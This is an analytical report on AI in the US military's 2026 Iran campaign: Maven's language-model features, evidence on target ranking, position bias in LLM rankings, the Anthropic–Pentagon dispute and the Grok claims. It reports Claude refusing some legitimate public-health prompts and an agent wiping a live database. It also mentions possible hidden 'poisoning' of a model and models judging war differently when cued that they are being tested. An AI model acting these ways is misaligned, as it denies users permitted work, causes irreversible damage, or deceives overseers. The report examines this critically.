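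In the truck example, an analyst might ask which roads near the shed similar vehicles had used at night during the past week. The software would first have to turn the question into a search of the stored detections. The language model could then describe the results, add information about the shed from intelligence reports, and propose waiting for a second vehicle or striking at once. An analyst could do the same work by filtering the detections and reading the reports, but it would take longer, and someone less skilled with databases might not manage it.

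Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, a software layer. Company documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools. Maven Threads lets users ask about documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio gives AI assistants access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build, without writing code, functions that use language models. The documents also describe a policy library that uses a language model to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, so these tools can influence a war even when they don't change a target list.

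Language models can introduce errors even when computer vision has worked correctly. A model may search the wrong week, overlook the one report that contradicts the rest, or change "possibly a launcher" to "a launcher", which makes the intelligence less accurate. It can also make detection errors more convincing. If a detection model regularly mistakes water tankers for launchers, a language model may find a nightly pattern of launcher movements that is really a water delivery. An analyst has to check the images to catch this, but the summary is meant to save analysts from looking at every image.

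In a 2023 Palantir video described by CSIS, an analyst asks an assistant about a battlefield, receives several courses of action, and advances parts of one from the same screen. The scenario was imaginary and showed features Palantir was still planning. In March 2026 the company published examples in which detections from outside software flowed into Maven, where an AI assistant could answer questions about them or recommend next steps. Those examples are closer to a working product, but they don't show which functions CENTCOM has turned on.

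### The demonstrations and the war in Iran

Stanley gave his demonstration while American aircraft were bombing Iran, but in the transcript he never links the target on the screen to Iran. He had also once led Project Maven, which made him an interested party. Another former senior defence official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and told DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war. The official also thought the video left out some of what the system does, so it may overstate AI's role in the war and understate the system's capabilities.

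Early press reports had attributed their accounts of Maven's use in Iran to unnamed people, but Stanley put it on the record in his written testimony to Congress in May. He said the Maven Smart System and a second product, the War Data Platform, had "enabled" US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He also said his teams had connected new sources of intercepted signals and met CENTCOM's requests for commercial data within 24 hours. According to Stanley, hundreds of people could use the same information at once, and the system served everyone from deployed operators to the President.

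Stanley made a similar claim in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic. In the passage published by The Debrief, he wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" had enabled American forces to attack 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. "Frontier" usually refers to the most advanced AI models, and Stanley used the sentence to illustrate what one language model could do for the department. Iran's ambassador cited the same three figures at the Security Council in November, so those figures had a better basis than newspaper tallies. However, Stanley wrote that the workflows enabled the strikes, not that AI carried them out.

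"Enabled" could mean that every target went through all the steps in the demonstration, or only that Maven supplied the map on which planners worked. Stanley gave Congress no figures for how many detections analysts rejected or how often the aircraft suggested by the software flew the mission. When DefenseScoop asked about the system's use during the move to its new status, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon.

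The evidence about Iran is strongest for the early steps. Stanley's testimony covers the collection and sharing of data, and CENTCOM had already confirmed that AI screened information and produced points of interest. For suggesting targets, assessing damage and choosing weapons, the public record depends mainly on press accounts of what unnamed people said.

Many of the strikes probably did not resemble the demonstration. Its sequence of a vehicle, a nearby unit and an attack minutes later fits mobile targets such as missile launchers. But according to Klare, the White House's list of targets from the first 38 days included 1,450 in Iran's industrial base, and factories don't move. The American military normally plans air missions through a cycle that begins 72 hours ahead and coordinates aircraft, crews and weapons. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still presented an AI system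 for that whole cycle as a proposal, though they acknowledged that parts of it might be in development and that secrecy limited what they knew. Maven may therefore have helped people find and manage fixed targets while older methods assigned the aircraft.

### Users and money

The Maven Smart System had 20,000 active users in 2025, according to the head of the NGA. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said about 50,000 people had access in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked part of the growth to the war.

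In his May testimony, Stanley reported over 50,000 users and a fourfold increase, but didn't give the starting date for the increase. If Mazol's January figure is right, the whole platform can't have grown fourfold between the start of the war and May. Stanley may have been counting from 2025, or counting only people working on the Middle East.

Most of these users probably never handle a target. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's remark that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data-analysis systems. The military now also uses it for logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its order covers (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).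 The total number of accounts therefore shows how widely the Pentagon has adopted the software, but is poor evidence of how many people took part in the bombing of Iran.

Funding for Maven has grown faster than its number of users. Palantir's first contract for the system, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) includes a request for $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management platform.

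More detailed budget documents show that funding for the programme that pays for Maven licences and related work rose from $103 million in 2025 to $240 million in 2026, and that the Pentagon requested over $2 billion for 2027. Over $1.5 billion of that would give more people access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The Pentagon plans to request more than $1.9 billion a year for the programme through 2031. Even so, $2.3 billion is less than a twentieth of the $58.5 billion it requested for AI and CJADC2, of which $46 billion would go to computing infrastructure. Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department can't train models on secret data in commercial data centres.

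The Army held classes for future Maven instructors from 23 to 27 February 2026, ending the day before the war began. Mike Clowser, who leads the Army's training plan for the system, said Maven was "being fielded so fast" that soldiers needed the training as soon as possible, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. His colleagues were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

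## Did generative AI rank the targets, and how would it do so?

Some part of the Maven Smart System probably ranked Iranian targets by priority. The evidence that a language model did the ranking is weaker. It is mainly a newspaper report, whose unnamed sources did not say which part of the software ranked the targets, and an official's description of a possible use.

### The two reports from March

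The newspaper report is The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*. Its most detailed claim comes from two people, who said that during planning for a possible strike, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and "prioritized those targets according to importance". Three people made the vaguer claim that Maven helped prioritise targets in the operations themselves. Only one said that Maven and Claude together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

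The phrase "Maven, powered by Claude" could describe several arrangements. Claude may have compared the records and written the ranking itself. It may have turned an officer's request into a query, passed it to a conventional scoring tool and presented the result. Or it may have summarised intelligence reports that analysts then used to judge each target's importance. Someone who used Maven every day could truthfully describe any of these in the Post's words, because all three would put a ranked list on the screen.

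On 12 March, a defence official told MIT Technology Review that the military might feed a list of possible targets to a generative AI system, which would rank the targets for people to vet. This is a much clearer account of the method than the Post's, but the official was describing what the military could do and did not confirm that anyone had done it in Iran. The official's account therefore does not confirm the Post's, though the two fit together well. The Post's story had already been public for about a week, and an official could find such a use plausible without having seen it happen.

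There is also evidence against a direct role for Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and AI models, as a sophisticated interface for the user. The article also calls Claude an add-on because much of Maven is older than large language models, but that doesn't show what Claude did once Palantir had connected it. Joshi's description is more relevant, though the article doesn't say how he knows. His description could be consistent with the Post's account if officers used Claude to obtain a ranking that other software had produced.

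Joshi's outline of how the American military plans strikes, in the same article, shows where a ranking would be useful. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, from which the operations staff write orders for the units. With thousands of entries, planners have to decide what to hit on the first night and decide again as reports come in. A ranking would help with both decisions, but it would not determine what belongs in the database, because intelligence staff have already decided that.

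Two specialist accounts add a little. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists by target type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. He gives no source for this and does not say which component does the ranking. RUSI lists prioritising courses of action among the tasks of Maven's tools. Choosing a course of action, such as destroying air defences before missile factories, can settle the order of hundreds of targets without software comparing them one by one. RUSI does not say whether a language model does the prioritising.

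The most that this evidence supports is that Maven produced ranked lists of targets and that Claude had some part in the process.

### From a list to an order

Before a language model can rank targets, a person or a program has to put all the relevant information into its input as text. That would include a record of each target's type and location, how sure analysts are about it, and when someone last checked it. It would also include the positions and weapons of the available aircraft, and the commander's aims, such as stopping missile attacks on shipping within two days. The person or program then instructs the model to rank the targets, and perhaps to give a reason for each ranking.

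The simplest method puts the whole list of targets into one request. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the target with the most probable label is ranked first. That label becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the second label, and so on for the remaining targets. The model never has to give any target an explicit score.

Other methods break the job up. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) compared two of them for sorting search results. One asks a separate yes/no question about each passage and sorts the passages by the probability of "yes". The other presents all the passages together, asks which is the most relevant, and sorts them by the probability of each option. With separate questions, no passage can affect another's score, so a model ranking targets this way could not take into account that two records describe the same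 building. Another method asks the model to choose between two items at a time and combines the answers, but a list of 100 targets contains 4,950 pairs.

A fixed scoring formula, such as a weighted sum, always ranks the same records in the same order, and an officer who disagrees with the ranking can find the number that caused it. But a formula can't use a fact that nobody has turned into a number. Suppose that, according to one intelligence report, a bridge carries the only road out of a missile base. A language model can move the bridge up the list for that reason, but a formula won't until an analyst raises the bridge's importance score.

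When a language model ranks targets, nobody has set how much each fact counts, and the weight may differ from one target to the next. The model can generate reasons for its ranking, but they may not match the calculation that produced it. A system could also use a language model to extract numbers from reports and a formula to rank the targets. "AI ranked the targets" would then be true of the system as a whole but misleading about the language model.

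### Does the same list always give the same order?

Language models often rank the same records differently when they arrive in a different order, though the order should make no difference. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, trace this to two features of the usual design. When the model processes an item, it can use the items before it but not those after it, so it treats the first item on a list differently from the tenth. The model also encodes the distance between pieces of text, and moving an item changes its distance from the instructions at the top.

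The same researchers measured the effect in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026). They had three small language models rank lists of 25 films or books for users whose past choices the models had as input, and presented each list in 20 shuffled orders. Their way of reading off the ranking involved no randomness, so any change came from the shuffling. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau:

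τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Without correction, the average score was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model and the data. A list of 25 items contains 300 pairs, so two rankings of the same list typically put 45 to 63 of those pairs in opposite orders.

One correction combined the rankings from three shuffles and raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. Another picked the top item, reshuffled the rest and repeated, which raised tau to between 0.76 and 0.83 but took 25 runs of the model for each list. A third was the best at getting a relevant title into the top five, but its rankings hardly agreed with one another, with tau below 0.13. A test that only checks whether the top choices are good could therefore miss the instability.

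In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito and colleagues changed the model itself so that it processes each item with the instructions and the user's history but without the other items. Tau rose to 0.98 or more. The smaller of their two models scored 0.82 out of 1 for ranking quality on films, against 0.85 for a similarly trained model with the ordinary design. The researchers acknowledge that their design discards comparisons between items. This could be a serious loss for targets, because the value of destroying one radar may depend on whether another covers the same area.

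These models are much smaller than Claude, and choosing films is very different from choosing targets. Larger models are steadier on at least some tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when researchers shuffled the answer choices in questions from the American law school admission test, leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 changed between 0.5 and 6.2 percent of their answers, while small models changed 25 to 30 percent. But each of those questions has one correct answer, which the best models nearly always find. Two targets may be nearly equal in value, and then a small influence is enough to swap their order.

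Larger models seem less protected from the effect of option order when a question has no correct answer. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the two options reversed the result in nearly half of the decisive cases for Claude-Sonnet-5, while GPT-5.6-Terra was almost unaffected. Military priorities fall somewhere between questions with a correct answer and matters of preference, since the records contain facts but people have to decide what they want to achieve.

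Gruber's results also differ widely between recent decision models, which return a probability for each answer and write no text. For one set of scientific claims, Gruber shuffled the passages that the models had to rank. Ranking quality fell from 0.525 to 0.180 for Drex Max v1.1. It fell by 0.130 for Perplexity Decider v1.2 and by only 0.049 for its successor, and it barely changed for Gemini Decision 1. Gruber considers this sensitivity to order harmless in a search engine, where an earlier stage has already put the best results near the top. It can't be called harmless for a target list whose entries arrive in the order that sensors recorded them.

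Tied scores cause a related problem. In one of Gruber's pilot tests, GPT-6 Luna gave 20 documents only about two different scores on average, so most of the ranking depended on the order in which they arrived. If a screen numbered such a list from 1 to 20, the ranking would look far more precise to an officer than the scores justified.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that option order affected the answers of all three closed decision models it tested, and presented a method that reduces the effect. In tests with 20 options on two open models, the method was correct 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 73.0 percent for presenting the whole list. A carefully built ranking tool could therefore be fairly stable, but an analyst who uploads a list to a general assistant and asks for the top ten may not have that protection.

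Running the request a second time gives only limited reassurance that a ranking is stable. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) had two small models rank lists of 20 items presented in eight different orders, then tested whether disagreement between two of the rankings predicted disagreement among four others. The correlations were weak, from −0.06 to 0.28. They rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the group of four included the original two, because Du was then partly comparing the rankings with themselves. For models like these, agreement between two runs is weak evidence about what a third would show.

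The effect of wording is less consistent. Gruber tried five other versions of the multiple-choice prompt on two models, and ranking quality changed by about 0.01 or less, but all of them asked for relevance. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that adding an explicit cue that the exchange was a test of alignment changed judgements about war across 20 versions of language models, and reduced the relative weight they gave to military and economic costs. Rewording a question may therefore have little effect unless the new wording hints at why the question is being asked. In a war, "Rank these by importance" could mean importance to Iran's missile force, to the safety of American ships or to a settlement, and each would give a different list.

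*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on decisions with stakes closer to those of targeting. The models compared two cases at a time to decide which homeless households, and which emergency patients, should get help first. The researchers counted circular choices, in which A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, and separately measured whether repeated runs produced the same final ranking. Llama made the fewest circular choices, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs, so a model that does well on one measure may not do well on the other. Pokharel and colleagues point out that neither measure can detect a bias that is perfectly consistent.

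*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a simulated conflict with three off-the-shelf models. All three tended to target civilian sites and dual-use sites, which serve both civilians and armed forces, and the danger to civilians rose as the simulation went on. The choice of model was the main predictor of legal and moral risk. How often the models proposed such targets in a simulation is weak evidence of what happens in Maven, where the data, instructions and checks are different. But the differences between the models are a reason to repeat any tests when one company's model replaces another's, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

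### A worked example

Suppose a system has to rank four sites. All the numbers here are invented. Each site has an importance score out of 10 and a confidence, meaning the probability that the site is still what its record describes. The system multiplies the two.

| Site | Importance | Confidence | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command post | 9 | 0.60 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Missile depot | 7 | 0.90 | 6.3 | 1 |
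| Barracks | 6 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 2 |
| Radar station | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 4 |

The command post is the most important site but comes third because analysts are not sure it is still in use. If new intelligence raised their confidence above 0.7, it would move to the top. This is sensible, and a language model given the same records might well produce the same order and a similar explanation.

Suppose the record for the barracks is ten years old, the army has since moved out, and the true confidence is 0.2. The site's real score is then 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, and it drops from second place to last. A smaller error could also change the ranking, because the barracks falls behind the command post once its confidence is below 0.9, and behind the radar station once it is below 0.6.

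The ranking does not reveal the problem, because the mistake was in the record before the ranking began. If the input contains only the type of site, its importance and the figure of 0.95, a good model should put the barracks second every time, whatever order the records are in, and so should another good model. The ranking would therefore pass every stability test described above.

A date or a conflicting report could change the result. If the record includes the words "last confirmed 2016", or a recent report mentions civilian traffic at the gate, a language model can take that into account without anyone having written a rule for it. This is an advantage over a simple formula, although the model may also give little weight to one line among hundreds of records. A formula can also account for age if someone adds a rule for it. For example, halving confidence for every five years since the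 last check would cut 0.95 to about 0.24 and the score to 1.4. Both approaches depend on the date having survived every transfer between databases.

Even the corrected score is too high, because multiplying importance by confidence treats an attack on the wrong kind of site as worth zero. If the old barracks is now a clinic, attacking it would be far worse than wasting a bomb. The site also stays on the list even if it ranks last. With the American and Israeli air forces together striking over 1,000 targets a day, by Hegseth's count, planners might reach the fourth site only hours after the second. In a campaign of that size, a target's rank may affect when planners attack it more than whether they do. To protect the people in the clinic, someone would have to check the record and take the site off the list.

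### Agent Network

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a tool that could make such rankings a routine part of command. It is one of the seven projects in Hegseth's January strategy. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department names Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as contributors, and says that the tool "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

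Agent Network launched more than two months after the heaviest bombing of Iran ended. The announcement lists the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners, but not CENTCOM. The project is therefore not evidence of how American forces ranked targets in March, though it does show what the Pentagon wants to do next.

It would go further than the use that the official described to MIT Technology Review, in which people give a model a list and ask it to rank the entries. Agents that scan continuously can produce options before anyone asks for them. The software then has to determine which findings become options and which the commander sees first, which amounts to a ranking even if a person makes every final choice. A commander is unlikely to choose an option that the software doesn't show. The promise of "seconds" also applies only to producing the options. An analyst may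 still need hours to find out that a barracks has become a clinic.

Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports concerns about the technology, starting with the limits of the models. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, had argued a year earlier that a language model can do only so much calculation for each token. He said a model will make errors on tasks that require more, so people should take extreme care with any use that requires accuracy. This limit matters less for ranking a few hundred scored targets, which takes little calculation, than for finding the best order in which one aircraft could visit ten targets, which has 3,628,800 possible sequences. But an agent can hand such a problem to ordinary planning software, so the objection is stronger against a language model working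 alone than against an agent with suitable tools.

Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits The Agent Times, thinks agents are more capable. He told the outlet that he had watched them compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He was more worried about a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call", and mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

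A Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct connection to Agent Network was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but conceded that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network throughout its development and use. But that testing will not catch the mistakes of an agent that another office has built for itself, and that agent's summaries could still end up among the intelligence that Agent Network scans.

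## Whose AI models were used?

Anthropic's Claude was probably the only large language model on the Pentagon's classified networks when the bombing of Iran began on 28 February. The government had banned it the afternoon before, but gave the military six months to phase it out. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief credited a rival model, Grok, with the efficiency of the early strikes. That claim is hard to reconcile with most of the other evidence, which suggests that Grok became available in Maven only after the first days of the war.

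### How Claude reached classified networks

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That November, Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to classified networks. CSIS reports that Anthropic was the first developer of leading AI models to work on those networks, and that Claude then supplied Maven's language functions.

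Much of the public detail about what followed comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. A Pentagon security agency spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it for top secret work. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

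The terms for Claude Gov were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones. They allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the use of AI to attack people without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see what the military typed into the model, and couldn't change the model or shut it down once a contractor had installed it.

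Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily". Palantir says its software works with any supplier's model, so the slow part was probably getting a model approved for the classified networks. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version of Claude for security and for its answers to realistic prompts before it went into operational use. A rival model would presumably need similar tests. Staff would also have to check that any tools they had built around Claude still worked with the new model, since two models can respond differently to the same instruction.

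### From a contract clause to a ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI service. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from December to March. Hegseth's strategy of 9 January hardened the Pentagon's position by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

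Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

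Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months.

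American operations against Iran began about nine and a half hours after Trump's post. The phase-out covered the whole period of heavy fighting, so using Claude in the bombing did not defy the president's order. But it shows how much the department still depended on a company it was calling a security risk.

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That put the deadline in early September.

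### What the two sides argued

Hegseth objected mainly to a supplier having any say over military operations. At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The Pentagon also argued that military policy or legislation already covered the uses Anthropic worried about, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If existing rules forbade the same things, Anthropic's limits should have added few restrictions. But the two sides could still have disagreed about what counted as autonomous warfare, and a commander might not have had time to settle that with a company's lawyers.

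As an example, Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made a similar argument without accusing Anthropic of hostility. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that operations become uncertain when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

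In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He called the company hostile because of its statements to the press and because, he said, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to mass surveillance partly on rights grounds. He argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans. He repeatedly offered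 to help the department move to another supplier.

The government's weakest claim was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to installed models, and the government did not rebut it. Michael left the claim out of his next declaration. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. That is possible in principle, and tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. But the government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, so the argument depended on Anthropic being less trustworthy than its rivals.

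There is better evidence that safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov had fewer restrictions, but a military user would still want to know, before an operation, which requests a model might refuse.

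Neither of the disputed limits obviously applied to what Claude reportedly did in Iran. CENTCOM says that people made the final decisions on strikes, and the intelligence concerned Iranian targets. Michael himself said the existing terms clearly permitted the use of Claude in the operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The two sides were arguing mostly about what the military might do later and who could rule it out in advance.

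### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the San Francisco case concerned a military procurement law, while the case before the federal appeals court in Washington concerned a 2018 supply chain statute.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March and ruled against the government in August. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The procurement law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She treated Michael's friendly email of 4 March as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext, along with the government's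 later talks with Anthropic about its new model, Mythos. According to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. But she wrote that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

The Washington court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States and Iran had agreed to a ceasefire the day before the ruling.

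On 25 September the same court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). His concern resembles the worry about refusals more than the accusation of sabotage.

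Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) attributes the different results to the different legal bases, but these explain only part of the disagreement. Lin also concluded that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while the Washington majority concluded that it had not.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said on 20 November that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour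 of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The court had not yet decided.

At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocked Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. While defending the first designation, the Justice Department had interpreted it much more narrowly than Hegseth's post implied. It told Lin that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

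It is less clear how far the military has stopped using Claude. Clearinghouse records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing the model, but government lawyers argued in San Francisco that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The military also got much of its access to Claude through other companies, so cancelling a direct contract would not by itself have removed Claude from Maven.

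### The statement about Grok

The claim about Grok comes from an environmental lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) describes the dispute as a conflict between protecting residents from pollution and the government's claim that national security requires the site. The Justice Department sided with xAI, and on 15 June it submitted a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

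Stanley said that the military used the "Grok Gov Model", derived from xAI's commercial products, inside Maven. He said that it had used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and called this a testament to "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model" (quoted in Fields, 2026, *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, The Hill).

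News reports disagree about what Stanley said had enabled the strikes. Fields and Common Dreams name Grok. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, a reprint of a report by the news agency AFP, names Maven. The passage in The Debrief supports AFP's version because Stanley credits Maven's workflows, although the end of his sentence credits Grok with the efficiency. Neither version supports headlines about Grok launching missiles, since a language model inside Maven does not fire weapons.

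The figures match the start of the war. By 5 March, CENTCOM had counted more than 2,000 targets, so the 96 hours were almost certainly the first four days. Yet several pieces of evidence suggest that Maven was running on Claude at the time:

- Michael said that the department had depended on a single AI vendor.
- Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told reporters at the company's conference in March that its products were "integrated with Anthropic" and would "probably" work with other language models in the future. By then the 96 hours were over.
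- CSIS, writing after the Pentagon had made agreements with other suppliers, still named Anthropic as the company behind Maven's language functions and could not tell which models would follow.
- AFP described Maven as "initially powered" by Claude.

Karp's remark is particularly useful because he had no obvious reason to understate how many models his company's product could offer the military. His remark doesn't rule out an early trial of Grok. Maven can host more than one model, so reports that officers used Claude would still be true if a few of them were also testing Grok. But if Grok had made the pace of the first four days possible, the Pentagon would hardly have depended on Anthropic.

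The most likely explanation is that Stanley used a result from Maven's first days in the war to show the value of a model added to the system later. He did not say when Grok was added, so his statement is good evidence that Maven contained Grok by mid-June but weak evidence that Grok helped with the opening strikes. Whether any language model explains the pace of those strikes is a separate question.

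A sworn statement carries legal risk if it is false, but "enabled" and "made possible" are vague enough to cover many degrees of involvement. Stanley's statement was also meant to help the Justice Department persuade a judge that cutting the data centre's power would harm the military, and a famous operation was a vivid example. The administration had also just broken with Anthropic and had reason to show that it had alternatives.

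Even if Grok had been essential in Iran, the military might not have needed the turbines. If the Pentagon installs Grok the same way as Claude, a copy already on a classified network could keep running without Colossus 2. The data centre would matter more for training new versions, or for any military work that runs there directly. Stanley also listed planning, report writing, logistics, personnel management and medical supplies among Grok's uses, so the government's case was not limited to the strikes.

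### The other models

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic on 27 February. CSIS reports that Google and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which merged with xAI earlier in 2026, have also agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. These agreements make classified work possible, but they don't show that each company's model is already running on those networks or that Maven uses it. For Grok, that evidence comes from Stanley, who called it one of four AI models "currently capable of supporting national security applications", according to The American Bazaar.

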